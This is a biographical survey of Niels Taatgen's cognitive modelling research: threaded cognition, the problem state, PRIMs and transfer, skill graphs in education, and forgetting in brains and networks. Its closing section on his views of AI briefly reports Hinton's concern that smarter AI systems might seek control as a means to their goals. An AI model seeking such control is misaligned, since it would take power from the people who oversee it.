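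EPIC, by contrast, has no central bottleneck, since any number of production rules can apply at once. Salvucci and Taatgen's evidence against this comes from a Swedish study in which drivers listened to sentences, said whether each made sense and memorised the last words. The task didn't require their eyes or hands, but when the car in front slowed down, they braked 0.56 seconds later than when they were only driving. The model braked 0.54 seconds later, because both threads needed so many production rules. However, it braked much sooner than the drivers did, after 1.0 seconds without the task and 1.54 with it, compared with about 1.6 and 2.2. Salvucci and Taatgen had no explanation for this difference.

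The theory is weaker at explaining how people decide which task comes first. Schumacher and colleagues later told the same participants to give priority to the tones, and the responses to the circles slowed again. The model matched this only because Salvucci and Taatgen started the second thread late, when the spoken response to the first task began. They accept that people can plan their multitasking, but argue that the planning must run in its own thread and compete for resources like any other thread. In *The Problem State Bottleneck*, Borst (2012) cites a later analysis by Andrew Howes and colleagues, which concluded that the best account of such delays needs cognitive control as well as bottlenecks.

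### The problem state

Jelmer Borst wrote his doctoral thesis in Groningen under Taatgen and van Rijn about another limit, the problem state. This is the working-memory slot that holds the intermediate result of a task. Someone solving 2x − 5 = 8 in their head, for example, has to remember 2x = 13. ACT-R allows only one problem state at a time, so threaded cognition predicts a conflict whenever two tasks need one. Working on paper avoids this conflict because the intermediate result remains visible.

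Borst, Taatgen and van Rijn published their main test in 2010. Fifteen Groningen students alternated between subtracting two ten-digit numbers and entering ten letters, one digit and one letter at a time. Each task had two versions:

| Task | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | No borrowing, so each column stands alone | Six borrowings, so students must remember whether they have just borrowed |
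| Text entry | The letters appear one by one | A word disappears after the first click, so students must remember it and their place in it |

Two students did not follow the instructions, which left 13 for the analysis. If the two difficulties had independent effects, making both tasks hard would slow students by the sum of the separate slowdowns. The slowdown was larger than that in both tasks. For instance, hard subtraction had no significant effect on how quickly students entered letters when text entry was easy, but it clearly slowed them when text entry was also hard. The combination also caused extra errors in subtraction. Errors in text entry followed the same pattern, but it fell just short of statistical significance.

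In the model, the extra slowdown comes from swapping problem states. When the slot holds the other task's information, a thread has to retrieve its own from declarative memory and put it back. This takes 300 milliseconds plus the retrieval time, and it happens at every switch when both tasks are hard. Sometimes the thread retrieves an outdated version, which leads to an error.

The model's response times typically differed from the students' averages by 35 milliseconds on one task and 88 on the other, though Borst and colleagues had used the same data to estimate how long retrievals take and how often they go wrong. The fit was worse for columns in hard subtraction problems that required no borrowing and did not follow a column that did. Students took 2.26 seconds on these columns and 1.47 on columns in easy problems, while the model took 1.76 and 1.58. Hard problems must therefore slow people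 down in some way that the model largely leaves out.

Two further experiments tested other explanations. One kept overall mental load equal across conditions. The other added a third task to test whether the tasks were competing for the inner speech people use to rehearse words, and it hid the previous subtraction columns so that students could not look back to see whether they had borrowed. Both experiments supported the problem state as the cause.

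Borst and colleagues then tested the model with functional MRI, which measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Earlier scans by Anderson's group had linked changes in mental representations to the posterior parietal cortex, near the back of the brain. Borst and colleagues first compared the model's predictions with activity in regions chosen in advance, one for each part of ACT-R. They also searched the brain for areas where activity rose and fell with that of each part of the model. On his page *When does doing two things at once work?*, Taatgen reports that the problem state bottleneck is associated with parietal activity. This supports the link between the problem state and the parietal cortex, but it doesn't establish that the problem state holds exactly one item.

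In his final theory, Borst kept the limit of one item but proposed two memory stores for intermediate results. In 2016, Menno Nijboer and others in Taatgen's group returned to the question of whether one slot is enough. Nijboer received his doctorate under Taatgen that year. According to the University of Groningen's *PhD ceremony M. (Menno) Nijboer* (2016), his research combined behavioural experiments with brain imaging and examined whether people avoid combinations of tasks that harm their performance.

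### The brain as a restaurant kitchen

Threaded cognition was also the subject of Taatgen's inaugural lecture as professor in Groningen, "Draden door de geest" (Threads through the mind). In a 2010 interview with the Dutch magazine *Elsevier* (van der Sman, *Niet alles kan tegelijk*), he compared the mind to a restaurant kitchen. The oven, the stove and the mixer each handle one thing at a time, and a queue forms when too many people order oven dishes. Yet diners get their main courses at the same moment, as if the kitchen had made them all in parallel. In Salvucci and Taatgen's original version of the comparison, the cook stands for the procedural resource and can also become the bottleneck.

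Taatgen stressed in the interview that the brain is made for multitasking, and that the skill lies in knowing which tasks go together under which circumstances. He and Salvucci brought their work together in the book *The Multitasking Mind* (2011), which according to Princeton Alumni Weekly includes practical guidelines for designers of multitasking systems. He received a European Research Council Starting Grant of €1.5 million to study why people multitask and how they can do so safely and productively. The grant also funded part of the work on PRIMs.

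### When people choose to switch

Threaded cognition suggests that people start a second task when the resources for it are free, whether or not it is a good moment. Ioanna Katidioti and Taatgen tested this in *Choice in Multitasking* (2014). Twenty-one participants answered e-mails by looking up information, much as customer service staff do, while chat messages arrived. They could choose when to switch to the chat.

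An earlier study by Salvucci and Peter Bogunovich had found that people sensibly wait for moments of low workload before switching tasks. In *Be a better multitasker!*, Katidioti and Taatgen (2013) therefore added a pause to the e-mail task to free up resources at moments of high workload. If people judged how much switching would disrupt their work overall, they should wait out the pause and finish what they were doing.

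Instead, the pauses led people to switch tasks at these moments. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Mining the Minds of Multitaskers*, participants handled the chat more efficiently this way, but leaving the e-mail task cancelled out the gain. They also did not get better at multitasking over time. The practical advice is to remove software delays at points where users have a lot to keep in mind.

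In *What Happens When We Switch Tasks*, Katidioti, Borst and Taatgen (2014) report three experiments in which pupils widened several seconds before people interrupted themselves to switch tasks. They attribute the widening to the decision to switch. The grant project also produced a method that uses pupil size to find the best moment to interrupt someone.

The project's *Final Report Summary*, published by CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, concludes that people choose tasks according to the resources available at the time. This often works well, and people even drove better with the radio on. It becomes dangerous when a driver on a quiet road starts a task that needs working memory and then suddenly needs working memory for the traffic too.

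## Reusable skills, classroom tests and his views on AI, 2013–2026

Threaded cognition explains how people combine two tasks they already know, but not why knowing one task makes another easier to learn, which psychologists call transfer. In 2013 Taatgen published a theory of transfer called PRIMs (primitive information processing elements), along with an extension of ACT-R of the same name.

ACT-R already offered one explanation. In 1985 Mark Singley and Anderson studied people who learned one text editor and then switched to another. They assumed that practice transfers to the extent that both tasks use the same production rules, but people benefited more from learning the first editor than this predicted. A rule that contains a command from one editor is useless in an editor with different commands, even if the thinking behind it is the same.

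Another possible explanation was analogy, but people often fail to notice analogies. In a 1980 study by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, participants read about a general who split up an army so that no group was heavy enough to set off the mines on its road. Only a few used this idea to work out how a surgeon could destroy a tumour with radiation without burning the healthy tissue around it. Taatgen also pointed out that analogy mainly helps people solve a new problem, whereas he wanted to explain how existing skills help them acquire an entirely new one.

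### Splitting a rule into its parts

Taatgen's solution was to break production rules into smaller pieces. In his example, participants see a letter and press with the index finger for A, the middle finger for B and the ring finger for C. An ordinary model needs two production rules for this. The first responds to the letter by starting a memory search for the matching finger, and the second triggers the press with that finger.

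In PRIMs, vision, memory, control of the hands and other parts of the mind exchange information through a shared workspace with a fixed number of slots. Each element either copies the contents of one slot to another or makes one comparison, such as checking whether two slots hold the same thing or whether a slot is empty. The elements contain no details of the task, so the model first loads any specific terms it needs, such as "mapping" for the link between letters and fingers, from memory into the workspace.

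Broken down this way, the two rules become eight steps. Suppose the same person then has to name the capital of each country that appears on the screen. The steps for both tasks are as follows:

| Step | Letters and fingers | Countries and capitals |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the task and load its first term | "mapping" | "capital" |
| 2. Check that there is something to see | C | France |
| 3. Copy the term to the memory request | "mapping" | "capital" |
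| 4. Copy what is on the screen to the memory request | C | France |
| 5. Check the task and load its second term | "press" | "say" |
| 6. Check that memory has supplied an answer | Ring finger | Paris |
| 7. Copy the term to the output | "press" | "say" |
| 8. Copy the answer to the output | Ring finger | Paris |

Only steps 1 and 5 depend on the task. The other six move or check information in the same way regardless of its content, so the second task can reuse them.

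Every model has these elements from the start, so transfer comes from how practice combines them. For instance, production compilation merges steps 3 and 4 into a single rule that copies both pieces of information at once. This rule mentions neither letters nor fingers, so someone who has learned it in the first task can use it immediately in the second. With more practice, the model also produces faster rules that include a task's specific terms and therefore work only for that task.

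The elements also need an order, which comes from instructions in declarative memory, as in the air traffic model. Here the instructions are short lists of steps that Taatgen calls operators. People can memorise instructions almost at once, but they learn new production rules only gradually.

Taatgen's program has 31 slots, which allow 504 different copying steps and more than 1,100 comparisons. These elements can form over a million pairs, most of them useless. According to the theory, people discover the useful combinations over years of learning. A weakness is that the researcher usually writes the operators for each task, and the amount of transfer a model predicts depends partly on how the researcher divides the task into steps.

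### From counting to brain training

Two tasks that seem unrelated can share these combinations. One of Taatgen's examples is counting and reasoning about categories. To count from two to five, a person recalls that three follows two, uses three to recall the next number, and stops at five. To decide whether a canary is an animal, the person can recall that a canary is a bird, use "bird" to recall the next category, and stop at "animal". In both tasks, the person uses each recalled item to recall the next until they reach the target. Practice at counting can therefore help a model learn to reason about categories.

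Taatgen then modelled Singley and Anderson's experiment with text editors. His model predicted the amount of transfer between the editors better than Singley and Anderson's original model did, and it reproduced how people improved with practice.

He also modelled two experiments on far transfer, meaning transfer between very dissimilar tasks. In one, by Jason Chein and Alexandra Morrison (2010), people trained on a demanding working-memory task and got better at the Stroop task, which involves naming the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue. In the other, by Julia Karbach and Jutta Kray (2009), people practised switching between tasks over several days. They got better at switching between other tasks, at the Stroop task and at a test of working memory.

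Taatgen attributes these gains to proactive control, which means preparing for a difficulty instead of reacting when it arises. Someone who gets ready to name a colour before the word appears is less likely to read the word by mistake. Preparation also helps in the training tasks, so the model learns general rules for preparing and can use them in other tasks.

### The dispute over far transfer

Many researchers doubt that far transfer occurs. Taatgen acknowledged in 2013 that the evidence was mixed. Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues had reported in 2008 that training working memory improved scores on a reasoning test. But several attempts to replicate this had failed, and a large study by Adrian Owen and colleagues had also found no transfer.

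Later reviews strengthened these doubts. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined earlier meta-analyses and reports that the benefits of training hardly extend beyond the trained task and similar ones. *Cognitive training*, by Gobet and Sala, reports no overall far transfer and little or no real difference between types of training. Other researchers, including Au and colleagues (2015) and Soveri and colleagues (2017), have found small effects, so part of the dispute is whether these average gains are real or just noise.

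Taatgen returned to the subject in a book chapter, *Theoretical Models of Training and Transfer Effects* (2020). He argues that two tasks can share knowledge at several levels of abstraction, and that transfer can occur at a very low level. He sees general knowledge as a by-product of learning a specific task. The benefit of training should then depend on whether it produces general rules that the other task needs and the person doesn't already have.

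Training can therefore fail to transfer in many cases. Adults may have learned most of the useful general rules long before they start a training programme, and more training doesn't necessarily help. In *Diminishing Return in Transfer*, Taatgen used PRIMs to model an arithmetic experiment by Peter Frensch, in which three types of training led to similar amounts of transfer after short training but not after longer training. The model supports the common belief that transfer decreases with expertise.

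However, if transfer depends on shared elements, well-chosen programmes should work better than others, but Gobet and Sala found hardly any such differences. Taatgen also modelled both far-transfer experiments after they had been published. His models therefore show how this kind of transfer could happen, but they are weak evidence that it does. A stronger test would be to use the models to predict which new training programmes will work, and then try those programmes.

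### Building a task from existing skills

Even a simple task requires many elements and rules, but people don't seem to assemble each new task from such small pieces. In *A Skill-Based Approach to Modeling the Attentional Blink* (2020), Hoekstra, Martens and Taatgen therefore grouped operators into larger skills, such as searching for something or remembering it, which a model can reuse whole.

They tested this on the attentional blink, a lapse that occurs when people look for two targets in a rapid stream of items, one every 100 milliseconds. People often miss the second target if it appears 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first, but rarely if it follows immediately. Hoekstra and colleagues first built models of three other tasks: finding a vowel among other letters, a simple memory task and a more complex one. They then combined four skills from these models (searching for a target, storing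 it in memory, retrieving it and reporting it) into a model of the attentional blink, adding only details such as what to look for.

There were two versions of the new model, which differed only in how they stored the targets:

- Separate: The model starts storing the first target as soon as it finds it. This takes about 200 milliseconds, during which it can do nothing else, so it may miss the second target.
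- Together: The model holds on to the first target until it finds the second and then stores both as one unit, so it misses neither.

The skill for storing targets separately came from the complex memory task, and the other from the simple one. Fabio Ferlazzo and colleagues had found the same contrast in people in 2007. The blink disappeared when participants had to report two targets, a vowel and a consonant, as a single syllable. In the model, the blink results from an unsuitable strategy rather than a fixed limit on attention. But the researchers chose the skills for each version themselves, so the model doesn't explain how people select them when they first read the instructions.

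### Finding skills in students' answers

If people learn new tasks by combining skills they already have, then knowing which skills a student lacks should help teachers. Tutoring programs usually rely on experts to list the skills a subject requires. Taatgen instead tries to discover them from students' scores.

Taatgen uses patterns in students' results to build a knowledge graph, in which each point stands for a combination of skills and holds the exercises that need it. If nearly everyone who solves exercise B also solves exercise A, but many students solve only A, then B probably requires every skill that A does, plus at least one more. If some students are better at A and others at B, the two probably require different skills.

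Taatgen first tried this with an entry test for arithmetic in Dutch vocational education. The publisher had organised the test by topics such as length, weight and time. But in *Identifying cognitive skills in student data with an application in education* (2023), Taatgen, Blankestijn and van Rijn found that the 413 students differed in more general skills, including reading and reasoning in several steps. In a pilot at two schools, teachers and students found a display of the graph helpful.

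For a larger study, Taatgen, Hoekstra and Blankestijn (2024), in *Data-driven cognitive skills with an application in personalized education*, used the answers of 2,480 students to a 21-question pretest from 2022. They sorted the students into 11 groups with similar answers. A program then tried different ways of arranging the questions in a graph, looking for the one that best fitted the scores of these groups. Four skills were enough, as a fifth hardly improved the fit:

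- Simple arithmetic: adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing.
- Large numbers and estimation: handling numbers with many zeros and prefixes such as mega and giga.
- Story problems: turning a description into a calculation.
- Multi-step reasoning: working through several calculations in a row.

The program only sorted the questions. The researchers interpreted the skills by comparing the questions, though they note that education experts should ideally do this.

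The study involved three first-year classes at Alfa College in Groningen. In the experimental class, 24 students used a website that showed their results for each combination of skills and let them choose exercises from the graph. Two other classes, of 23 and 19 students, had the same course and exercises but no access to the website. All the students took the pretest in the first week, then had seven weeks of lessons, a practice exam, three more weeks of practice and a final exam.

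The classes' average test scores did not differ noticeably. In the experimental class, 14 of 24 students passed (58%), compared with 8 of 23 (35%) and 7 of 19 (37%) in the other two. With five fewer passes, the experimental class would have had about the same pass rate as the others. More students had dropped out of the comparison classes before the end. Because the classes had different teachers, Taatgen and colleagues did not run a significance test on the comparison.

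There was better evidence that the graph measures something real. Students' scores on one combination of skills predicted how well they did on new exercises of the same kind, even after the researchers allowed for general differences between students. This also held across all the data, including the classes that never saw the graph. However, this doesn't show that the graph helped students learn. In a survey, 12 students gave average ratings of 3.9 out of 5 for insight into their own level but only 2.6 for motivation. They disliked having to switch between the website with the graph and the one with the exercises.

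### A second trial and a model for education

The National Education Lab AI (NOLAI) has been running a project since January 2024 on percentages in economics lessons in vmbo-t, a type of Dutch pre-vocational secondary school. NOLAI describes the project in *Learning to calculate with percentages in a personalised manner*, and Taatgen presents it as a current project in his slides *AI in het onderwijs* (AI in education). Students take an initial test, then practise for seven weeks with either the knowledge graph or the method of Rekentuin, a Dutch practice program known in English as Math Garden. They take a final test in the eighth week.

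Rekentuin rates students and exercises much as chess organisations rate players. When a student solves a hard exercise, the student's rating rises and the exercise's rating falls. This works well for multiplication tables, where the exercises differ mainly in difficulty, but a single rating can't show that a student is good at equations and poor with large numbers. Both groups in the trial receive exercises suited to their level, so comparing their results should be a better test of the value of the graph itself than the study at Alfa College was.

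Taatgen also describes a more gradual way to represent skills. Every exercise has a set of probabilities x that it requires each skill, and every student has a set of probabilities s of having each one. The student needs all the required skills to succeed. If the skills are independent, the expected score is the product of one term for each skill:

Expected score = Π (1 − x(1 − s))

For example, an exercise has a 100% chance of requiring addition and a 50% chance of requiring skill with large numbers. A student has a 90% chance of knowing the first skill and a 40% chance of knowing the second. The terms for the two skills are 0.9 and 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, and multiplying them gives an expected score of 0.63. A machine-learning program compares such predictions with real scores and adjusts the probabilities step by step to reduce the error.

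Taatgen next wants to build a specialised model for education that combines this approach with a language model. He reports that a combined model reduced the prediction error from 0.28 to 0.23. He concludes in the slides that ordinary language models are not enough for personalised learning.

### Brain-inspired hardware and temporary forgetting

From 2020 to 2025, Taatgen was Research Director of the Bernoulli Institute, which brings together mathematics, computer science and AI in Groningen. He is also affiliated with CogniGron, a Groningen research centre where he works with materials scientists on neuromorphic computing, or hardware modelled on the brain. He told Posthuma (2024), in *We joked*, that today's computers have a logic-based design from the 1950s that limits computing power and wastes energy when they run neural networks. CogniGron is developing materials and designs better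 suited to these networks.

Taatgen draws on the study of human thinking as well as the brain. In 2025 he published a paper with Girão, Tiotto, Borst and Chicca on working memory in spiking neural networks, whose units exchange brief pulses as nerve cells do.

Taatgen has also worked with Gido van de Ven and others on forgetting. A neural network that learns a new task can lose what it learned before. A common remedy, called replay, is to keep training the network on examples of the old task. But as van de Ven explains in his lecture slides, *Forgetting in Brains and Machines* (2026), networks with replay still get worse at the old task for a while when a new one starts. Tests before and after training can miss this dip because performance recovers before the second test.

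One question in the slides is whether the same happens to people. An experiment could test this by having people learn one task, then practise it together with a second while researchers keep testing them on the first. Milan van Maldegem is studying temporary forgetting in people for a doctorate with Taatgen and van de Ven. In October 2026 the three published "Lost, then found: transient forgetting in humans and machines" with Hans Op de Beeck and Tinne Tuytelaars. The paper treats forgetting in people and neural networks as related phenomena, in which knowledge that seems lost can return.

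### His views on AI

Taatgen has made few public statements about AI in general. He gave the interview with Posthuma in October 2024, shortly after John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics for their work on neural networks. He called generative AI a big step forward, but said that large language models often made significant mistakes in everyday logical reasoning. He added that people adapt remarkably well to new circumstances and that computers had not yet reached that level.

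His point about logical reasoning is now dated. Since late 2024, AI companies have released models that reason step by step before they answer, and the best of these solve logical problems much better than the models he described.

Asked about Hinton's warnings, Taatgen agreed that AI is dangerous, but he was more concerned about people misusing it than about it taking over the world, which he associated with science fiction. He saw such misuse as a threat to democracy and privacy, and gave the example of Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used Facebook users' personal data in American election campaigns. Hinton considers a takeover a real possibility because AI systems more intelligent than people might seek control as a means to whatever goals they have. Taatgen did not address that argument in the interview.

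He also argued that universities should teach all students the basics of AI instead of concentrating on ChatGPT and similar systems. He said AI was changing too fast for anyone to know where it would be in two years, and that European legislation was already falling behind. The underlying principle of machine learning would remain useful: a system makes a prediction, compares it with the correct answer and adjusts its settings to reduce the difference.
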